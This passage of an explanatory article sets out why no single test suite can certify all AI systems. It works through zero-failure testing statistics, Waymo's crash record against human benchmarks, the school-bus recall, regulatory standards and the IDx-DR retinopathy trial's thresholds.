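# Why no single test suite can certify all AI systems, and what verifiable testing would require

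## What a certificate claims and what a test can show

AI systems now drive cars, check photographs of the retina for signs of disease and answer questions on nearly any subject. The people who build, buy or regulate these systems test them first, and in some fields the testing ends in *certification*, a formal statement by a responsible body that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. For example, the body might certify a car to carry passengers in one city without a driver. Although these systems are all called AI, no single exam can cover them all with a pass mark that means the same thing everywhere.

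A single exam for all AI systems is hard to write. A driverless car has to brake for a cyclist who comes out from behind a parked van, but an eye-screening device can't be tested on that because it only takes in retinal photographs. A chatbot could take written exams on traffic law and eye disease, but full marks on both wouldn't show whether a car brakes in time or a device detects a damaged retina in a blurred photograph. The three systems have little in common beyond being software. A shared test could check that each starts up, responds within a set time and survives malformed input, but those checks don't cover what people worry about with a driverless car.

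In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft for comment, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. Under this framework, organisations assemble assessments to fit their own systems, because requirements and evaluation methods differ so much between applications.

### The terms

A *test suite* is a fixed collection of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. One example is a thousand retinal photographs, each with a specialist's diagnosis, and a rule for counting how often a system agrees with the specialist. The count means little without a stated *domain of use*, which is the set of conditions and inputs the system's makers intend it for, such as adults with diabetes photographed with one type of camera. Car engineers use the term operational design domain, and the definition quoted by Wiesbrock (2026) in *Probabilistic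 Modelling of Operational Design Domains* covers environment, geography, time of day and features of the traffic or road. The domain is harder to define for chatbots. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), from the US National Academies, notes that large pre-trained models have a far broader scope than earlier systems, which makes their range of environments harder to characterise for safety purposes.

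A *failure mode* is a particular way in which a system goes wrong, such as a late brake, a missed case of eye disease or an invented drug dose. Some failure modes do more harm than others. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define risk as the probability of a negative event combined with its severity, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) tells testers to choose their tests according to the risks of the system they are testing. The same document defines validation as confirming that a system meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application", so a system can be validated only for a particular use.

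The *reliability threshold* is the highest failure rate, or the lowest performance, that somebody has agreed to accept for a given use. It must be set before the test. For example, a threshold might be that a diagnostic device misses at most 1 in 20 patients with the disease. Tolerable risk depends on context, even for the same machine. The National Academies give the example of the same aircraft in commercial and in military service.

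A threshold also needs a *unit of exposure* against which testers count failures, such as a mile, a patient, a flight hour, or a conversation. The right unit depends on the system. An emergency shutdown system in a nuclear reactor sits idle nearly all the time, so an operator would learn very little from its failures per hour, and engineers count failures per demand instead. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour.

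*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a system received in testing and those it receives in use. A clinic can cause one by buying a new camera, even if the software doesn't change.

### Passing a list of cases and bounding a failure rate

Suppose a chatbot answers 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly. That result covers only those 1,000 questions, but the buyer wants to know how often the chatbot will be wrong on questions nobody has written yet.

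NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the agency's guidance on evaluation statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions that the set samples. The margin of error is wider for generalized accuracy because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. On a set of hard science questions, some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A purchaser who read only the benchmark rankings would have seen one model ahead of the other, despite weak evidence that it was better at such questions in general.

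Even generalized accuracy does not measure performance in use, because "questions similar to those in the benchmark" may not be the questions that patients, drivers or lawyers ask. Software engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) remarks that people speak loosely of a product's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and Littlewood knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in a different one.

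So a certificate that states a failure rate in use needs an argument for extending the test results to untested cases. The simplest such argument is a short calculation.

### The zero-failure calculation

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability $p$, independently of the other trials. It passes one trial with probability $1-p$ and all $n$ trials with probability $(1-p)^n$.

If the threshold is 1 failure in 100, a system that fails at exactly that rate has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure. A clean run of 100 is therefore weak evidence that a system's failure rate is below the threshold. At 299 trials, that probability falls just below 5%, so a tester who sees 299 successes in a row can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

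In general the tester solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is very nearly $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$ for small $p$. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure, 95% confidence | Trials without a failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
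| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Making the threshold ten times stricter requires ten times as many trials. How practical that is depends on what counts as a trial. Testing on three thousand photographs is a modest project, but when the trials are miles driven and the failures are deaths, the same calculation requires hundreds of millions of miles.

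The 95% is the *confidence level* of the method. If the true rate were at the threshold or worse, at most 5 such tests in 100 would come out clean. It does not mean that this system has a 95% chance of being good enough. To claim that, a tester needs some view, before the test, of how good the system was likely to be, and can conclude little without one. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer who starts in complete ignorance and watches a program run for some number of hours without failure can give only even odds that it will run for the same number of hours again without failure.

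*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) proposes the method for certifying software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkout tills. Clearing a child to buy alcohol is a matter for the regulator, while flagging an adult takes a minute of a shop assistant's time. The method therefore raises the software's cut-off age until it flags every minor in a test set, then reports how many adults it still clears. In a simulation with 600 minors, the cut-off was an estimated age of 26.9, and the software cleared 71% of adults. With 1,500 minors the cut-off was lower, at 25.1, because the smaller sample happened to contain one extreme misjudgement.

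A "zero failures" claim means little without the rate at which the software wrongly flags adults, because software that flagged every customer would pass the children's half of the test perfectly. Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results also makes the system look somewhat better than it is, as Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge. Fixing the cut-off beforehand would be stricter, but the certifier would then need a rule for what happens when the software fails.

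### Where the calculation can go wrong

The formula rests on three assumptions, and a tester can violate any of them without noticing.

Test results may not be independent of one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that makes a series of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions. Failures can also cluster because a first error corrupts the program's internal state. Successes can cluster too. Ten thousand video frames from one drive down one sunny street provide far less evidence than ten thousand independent trials. Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, but that in some scenarios a spotless record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures.

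The trials must also resemble real use. When British assessors examined the software of the Sizewell B reactor's protection system, the target was at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The testing was intensive, but Littlewood reports that the tests were not statistically representative of the demands the reactor would make, so nobody could calculate a failure rate from them. Experts combined the tests with other evidence and agreed that it supported a claim of 1 in 1,000 and no better. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough. Relaxing the target may well have been reasonable, but the evidence did not show that the software met the original one.

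Finally, the system must stay the same. A programmer who repairs a fault may introduce a worse one, and the record from before the repair contains no information about the new fault. Littlewood therefore recommends treating a repaired program as new and restarting the count of failure-free trials. By that standard, a chatbot whose maker updates it every few weeks never accumulates much of a record.

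### One wrong answer, and the right mix of cases

In ordinary software, a failed test usually points to a fault that a programmer can find and remove. But a neural network's behaviour comes from a great many numerical parameters that an algorithm adjusted to fit examples, and no engineer can look up the one that made it label a cat as a dog. Wiesbrock argues that counterexamples to such a system can probably always be found, and that misclassifying one case in 10,000 may be perfectly satisfactory. A single wrong answer is therefore poor grounds for rejecting a learned system, and the tester has to find out how often wrong answers occur.

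A system can meet the threshold and still usually fail the zero-failure test. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 200, half the threshold of 1 in 100, will get through 299 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. A single failure means the test has not established that the rate is below the threshold, but it is far from showing that the rate is above it.

Testers can instead allow some failures, but they then need more trials. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence takes 473 trials if one failure is allowed. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the case where the tester also wants good systems to pass. For a system with a failure rate of 1 in 200, a threshold of 1 in 100 and a 5% risk of error in either direction, the formula gives about 3,130 cases, of which the system may get roughly 22 wrong. A worked example in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative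 Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) uses 100,000 images containing stop signs from German streets, and the recogniser passes if it misses fewer than 149. The number of failures allowed has to be set in advance, because a tester who adds trials after each failure until the total looks acceptable has more than a 5% risk of passing a bad system.

When a test result is a rate, the mix of cases matters as much as their number. Wiesbrock imagines a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and two testers with 1,000 pictures each. The first uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy. The second uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. If the customer was promised 90%, the first tester passes the program and the second fails it, though both scored it correctly. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and at that ratio the program's accuracy is 90.7%.

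The remedy is to draw cases at random from real use, or to estimate how common each type of case is and weight the results accordingly. Weighting requires only one ratio for cats and dogs, but for a railway it requires a model of weather, track, signals and people. Wiesbrock spends most of the paper building that model, and any mistake in it carries over into the reported failure rate.

A correct average can still hide an important failure. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train's detector must miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. Averaged over equal numbers of each, the miss rate is almost exactly the permitted one, but dark-skinned people face double the permitted risk. A threshold meant to protect everyone has to hold for each group separately, so each group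 needs its own full-sized test.

A *verifiable test* is one whose sponsor states the threshold, the method and the source of the data, so that an outsider can repeat it and could find that the system fails. "Our age-check scored 97% on an internal safety suite" gives an outsider nothing to repeat. But if the sponsor claims that "at most 1 in 1,000 under-age customers gets through, shown with 95% confidence by 2,995 such customers drawn at random from these shops, none of whom got through", somebody else can go to the same shops and draw another 2,995. The second sample should be new customers, because the developer may have trained the software on the first. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a voluntary programme begun in July 2026, guards against this by running models on data that NIST keeps sealed off. The programme opened with separate image-analysis tasks for quantum science,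 genomics and public safety.

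## Self-driving cars: how many miles show that a car is safe enough

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Human drivers therefore average more than 90 million miles per death, and a driverless fleet has to go considerably further than that without a death before its record is good evidence of safety. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American research institute RAND, calculates how much further. At the time, Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven itself about 1.3 million miles.

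### Three calculations from 2016

Under the zero-failure formula, a fleet that never kills anyone has to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A real fleet will have some deaths, so the tester has to estimate a rate. Deaths occur at random, so a count of $x$ deaths typically differs from its average by about $\sqrt{x}$, and the relative error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{x}$. To estimate the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, the tester needs $1.96/\sqrt{x} = 0.2$, or 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the imaginary fleet.

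The third calculation is for a developer who wants to prove that the cars are better than people. Call the human death rate $\lambda_0$ and the fleet's true rate $\lambda_1$. The distance needed is

$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 keeps the risk of passing a fleet that is no safer than human drivers down to 5%. The 0.842 keeps the risk of failing a fleet that is safer down to 20%. For cars that are 20% safer than human drivers, the formula gives 11 billion miles. Leaving out the 0.842 cuts this to 5 billion, but then the safer fleet has only an even chance of passing. Because the difference in the denominator is squared, small improvements take many more miles to prove. An improvement of 5% takes 215 billion miles.

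The distances are much shorter for commoner events:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

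Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale. They recommended simulation, scenario tests, pilot schemes, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

The arithmetic is still correct, but fleets have grown. Waymo, which began as Google's project, reports that its robotaxis drive more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). At that pace, they would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But Kalra and Paddock were asking about evidence gathered before release, and most of Waymo's miles come from a taxi service already open to the public.

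### Objections to the statistics

Driverless Future, a website on self-driving cars, criticized the RAND calculation partly for counting deaths instead of fatal crashes, since a single crash can kill several people. This point is right, but counting crashes makes the test longer. With the 2015 figure of 32,166 fatal crashes, the human rate falls to 1.03 per 100 million miles, and the distance the cars must drive without a death rises to 291 million miles.

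A more serious objection is that a car that rarely has minor crashes is probably also good at avoiding fatal ones, so testers can learn a lot from injuries and minor damage long before the car has driven enough miles to measure its fatality rate. This seems mostly right, but nobody knows whether the human ratio of minor to fatal crashes holds for machines, as *Driverless Future* concedes. A car could drive safely in city traffic yet have a fault that appears only at high speed. Two Waymo recalls in 2026 were for faults of roughly this kind. Waymo's cars could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On faster roads, they might also slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

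Driverless Future also questions whether a mile is the right unit of exposure. About a quarter of American driving is on interstate highways, but only about 12% of fatal crashes happen there, so a company could build up mileage quickly on these safer roads. The site suggests counting intersections passed, because many accidents happen there.

Another way to reduce the distance is to count evidence gathered before the road test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) does this with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor first states a limited belief, such as their confidence, based on design reviews and simulations, that the car meets its target. The calculation then uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with that belief. In one example, the required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million. A follow-up,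 *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), points out that this reduction is for a record with no deaths. The reduction also depends on the starting belief, so outsiders can check the result only if they can also check the design reviews and simulations.

### Waymo's record

Waymo keeps a public table that compares its crashes with those of human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

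| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes (approx.) | Expected at the human rate (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |

The last two columns follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The city figures imply that two of the three serious crashes happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

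With a count as small as three, chance could have produced one crash or six instead. Waymo accounts for this by calculating exact Poisson intervals around its rates. This method treats crashes as independent random events and finds the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the count. For a count of three, the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 expected crashes. Even 8.8 is far below 58, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

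The most recent months may look a little better than they were, because Waymo needs a police report to class an injury as serious and marks a crash as "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication. At the end of March, the count was also about 3, compared with about 50 expected.

Waymo counts any crash in which its car and another party made contact, whoever caused it. A better driver could have done little about many of the remaining crashes. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviewed 45 crashes from a six-month period. The Waymo was not moving in 24 of them and was hit from behind in another 7. Waymo's own breakdown by crash type fits this. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169.

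### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo estimated the human column in that table from police crash reports and official mileage figures for the counties where its cars drive. It counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways, where its cars had driven few miles.

It then counts vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two cars is one crash but involves two drivers. In 2022, police across the United States recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's figure is the number of crashed Waymos per mile, so comparing it with the 1.9 would make the company look much worse than it is.

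NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, whereas driverless-car companies must report every crash with an alleged injury. Waymo therefore raises the human injury-crash rate to account for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, the human benchmark drops from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage drops from 82% to about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, because it has no good estimate of how many go unreported.

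The last adjustment is for location. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, and taxis drive more where there are more customers. Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there. It can't do the same for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis drive a larger share of their miles then than humans do, the benchmark understates how often humans would crash under the same conditions.

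*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal paper by Waymo's researchers, describes the method. Waymo also lets anyone download its mileage by area and the federal report number of each crash, so outsiders can redo the calculation. But they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage, because no federal rule requires companies to report how far their driverless cars go.

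### The insurers' count

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To account for underreporting, the study removed trivial crashes from the driverless total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total.

The three researchers began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents, and then excluded incidents that happened on private property, involved a human driving or weren't really crashes, which left 736. They read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymos with nobody at the wheel.

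Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles in that time. It had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate, by 3% in the paper and 4% in the IIHS summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The estimate is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Its exact Poisson interval, from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it, is too wide to show whether Waymo's cars crash more or less often than people in Austin.

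Most of the gap between the 68% reduction and Waymo's 82% and 95% exists because the 68% includes crashes that only damaged property, which Waymo leaves out of its main table. For crashes with injuries, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

The two sides' figures for San Francisco are harder to reconcile. The table below compares the human injury-crash rates they used. The middle column shows Waymo's benchmark without the adjustment for underreporting, which makes it more comparable with the IIHS figure.

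| City | Waymo's benchmark, per million miles | Without the adjustment | IIHS benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles the two benchmarks nearly coincide, although they come from different methods and partly different years. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high as the one from Teoh and colleagues. The most likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues used human crashes and mileage from the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets its cars used, which were roughly within the city itself. The official mileage figures may also be wrong. Those for San Francisco and Phoenix changed abruptly in 2024, and Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state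 reporting.

Waymo's benchmark is probably the fairer one for San Francisco, because people who drive on crowded streets crash more. Waymo has far fewer injury crashes there under either benchmark, but the size of the estimated reduction depends a good deal on which one is used. It is 76% with the IIHS benchmark and 90% in Waymo's table.

Nearly half of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. This explains some of the advantage on injuries, but it can't explain all of it, because crashes without injuries were also 63% less frequent.

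None of these figures apply to driverless cars in general. Teoh and colleagues also found 41 police-reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, a company that stopped driverless operation in 2023. They could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because only Waymo publishes its mileage in enough detail.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. To pass that test, a company must drive the distance without a death, and Waymo's cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. Without any deaths, Waymo would be within a few weeks of passing.

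Two fatal crashes in 2025 involved a Waymo that did not run into anybody. In January a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of vehicles that included an empty, stationary Waymo, and one person died. In September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian. Less than a second later another car struck the motorcyclist, and its driver fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).

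Leaving such crashes out would be fair only if the comparison also left out human-driven cars that were hit while standing still, and crash data rarely make that possible. Waymo doesn't assign fault, which it regards as a legal question.

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about 3 deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's true count is only two, an average human fleet would have two or fewer about 43% of the time by chance. This comparison is rough because the national rate is based on people killed, whereas we want to know how often a Waymo car is involved in a fatal crash, and one crash can involve several cars. Data from Teoh and colleagues allow a closer comparison. They counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of non-freeway driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars should have been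 involved in about 6 fatal crashes, and the chance of two or fewer is about 6%.

So by one measure the record is uninformative, and by the other it leans in Waymo's favour but falls just short of the usual standard of proof. Waymo does not claim more than this. It says it has driven too few miles to test for a difference in deaths, and it reports deaths only together with serious injuries.

The serious-injury figures are better evidence. A car that avoids about 95% of crashes that seriously injure people is unlikely to be as deadly as a human driver. Waymo also reconstructed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulator's accuracy, and Waymo was testing its own product.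 The published comparison also leaves out freeways, where speeds are highest.

### New software and stopped school buses

Many versions of the software drove the 271.3 million miles, so the total is not a single driver's record. Littlewood advises treating a repaired program as new and restarting the count, which would leave each version with only a small share of those miles.

Waymo pools the software versions because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare. It adds that recent miles make up most of the total, which is fair, since the fleet covered nearly a fifth of it between April and June 2026. The company relies on separate tests before deployment to decide whether a new release is safe. Driverless Future argues that changing software has an advantage, because a developer who learns of a fault can correct it in every car at once or ground the whole fleet. But an update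 can also introduce a fault, as one did in 2025.

In every US state, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. Waymo's cars were programmed to follow this rule, and they had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a bus, wrongly calculated that they were blocking it, and drove past while its stop arm was still out. This behaviour first appeared with that release, although the feature was older.

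Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. Its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and the company started sending out a correction on 5 November. The fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so the faulty version drove about 14 million miles. Over that distance, an average human fleet would have about three serious-injury crashes and 0.15 deaths. Even if the faulty version had no crashes, that would only just have been enough to show that it was better than people at avoiding serious injuries, and it would have been useless for comparing deaths.

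It also wouldn't have revealed the fault, because a car that drives past a bus while children are boarding doesn't change any count in the table unless there is a collision. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from those weeks and no collisions. When one of its cars struck a child near an elementary school in January 2026, as NHTSA recorded, the crash added one to the injury count.

The correction reached all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025, and Waymo filed a formal recall in December, but the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes one from 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals.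 The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. The software had behaved cautiously, but a test of the software alone would not have covered the assistant, who made the mistake.

Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus. The Waymo did better than the average driver on that street because it stopped first. But Texas law applies regardless of what other drivers do, and the human average seems to be the wrong threshold for this kind of failure.

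In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the repair. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March. To calculate a failure rate, a tester would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars had met. Mileage can't replace that count, because a fleet that drives mostly at night or in August will meet hardly any stopped school buses.

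### How regulators set the bar

American federal law does not require a driverless car to meet a set failure rate or pass a driving test before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal equipment standards, and NHTSA intervenes when it finds a defect. Researchers and companies chose to compare driverless cars with average human drivers, and no regulator has made that comparison a requirement.

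Many people think the average human crash rate is too low a standard, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Driverless Future argues that no society would accept machines that crash as often as people do, and Teoh and colleagues write that beating the human crash rate does not by itself make a car safe. In simulation, Waymo compares its cars with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. It can't make this comparison with crash rates, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Insurance data offer a partial substitute. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models.

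The United Kingdom has adopted the higher standard in law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to draw up safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, but it gives no failure rate for such a driver. In June 2025 the government set the start of the full scheme for the second half of 2027.

United Nations rules, which many countries outside the United States apply to new cars, use a similar idea. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's attention. It forbids the system to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and its guidance specifies how quickly a skilled human would react in certain situations. An assessor can check whether the system meets this standard one scenario at a time, without waiting for cars to drive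 hundreds of millions of miles. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed a draft regulation for automated driving in general. The draft relies on tests, audits of the manufacturer, reports on how the system performs on the road, and a safety case.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer lists what could go wrong, explains what it has done about each hazard, sets criteria for acceptable performance and shows that the system meets them. The evidence can include crash statistics, simulations, track tests and a plan for monitoring the cars in service. The American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, lists what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle has to address and calls for an independent assessment of the case. The standard is voluntary and doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or a maximum crash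 rate.

Waymo prepares its own safety case, which aims for the "absence of unreasonable risk". It sets acceptance criteria, checks each new software release against them before deployment, and afterwards uses the crash table to see whether the process worked. Waymo has published its criteria, so outsiders can dispute them. But it chose them itself, and a competitor could choose different ones for its own safety case.

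## Diagnosis: an eye-screening device with a fixed threshold and a sepsis alarm that failed in a new hospital

A driverless fleet must drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that its rate of fatal crashes is low, because such crashes are rare. The diseases that diagnostic software looks for are much more common, so a trial with several hundred patients can measure how often the software misses a case. Deciding how many missed cases to accept is harder, and so is knowing whether a result from one group of patients will hold for another.

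### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It is the leading cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Doctors can treat it best when they find it early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should.

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, checks for diabetic retinopathy in an ordinary doctor's office. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye. Within seconds the software reports that it has detected "more than mild" retinopathy, that it hasn't, or that the photographs aren't good enough. No doctor looks at the photographs. In April 2018 the device became the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine to be authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

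The main evidence came from a trial by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 primary care practices. Staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the first pictures after four hours of training. A professional photographer then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded these by majority vote without knowing the software's results, and the researchers treated the readers' verdict as the correct diagnosis.

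IDx, the company behind the device, paid for the trial. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and held the images and results until the end, to keep IDx from influencing the result.

The software and the experts both gave a result for 819 people. The experts found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them, and the software flagged 173 of these, so its *sensitivity*, the share of sick people a test flags, was 87.4%. The software cleared 556 of the other 621, so its *specificity*, the share of healthy people a test clears, was 89.5%. The figures people usually quote, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model corrects for the trial's deliberate recruitment of extra patients with high blood sugar, who were more likely to have the disease.

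### Who chose the thresholds

The trial needed two thresholds because, as with the age-check software, a device that flagged everybody would never miss a case. Abràmoff and colleagues set them in advance at 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity.

Missed cases and false alarms do different amounts of harm. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, lists a missed case as the main risk because it can delay treatment. The summary adds that the disease progresses slowly, so a later screening may still catch it. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist, whom people with diabetes should see once a year anyway.

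The company's team designed the trial, and FDA advised on the endpoints and statistics. FDA's summary explains the thresholds only as "reflecting anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements", which means they depended partly on how many patients the company expected to recruit. Neither the summary nor the paper derives 85% from the number of missed cases that patients or doctors would tolerate.

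The number of patients matters because the formal test used lower figures. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less and a specificity of 77.5% or less. The 85% and 82.5% were the levels of performance the trial was designed to detect. The number of sick patients needed to rule out a sensitivity of $p_0$ when the true value is $p_1$ is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.04\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

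The 1.96 limits the risk of passing a device whose true sensitivity is $p_0$ to 2.5%, and the 1.04 gives a device whose true sensitivity is $p_1$ an 85% chance of passing. With $p_0$ at 75% and $p_1$ at 85%, the formula gives 149 patients with the disease, the number Abràmoff and colleagues planned for. To show that sensitivity exceeded 85%, using a device whose true sensitivity was 87%, they would have needed about 2,750 patients with the disease and more than 11,000 patients in all.

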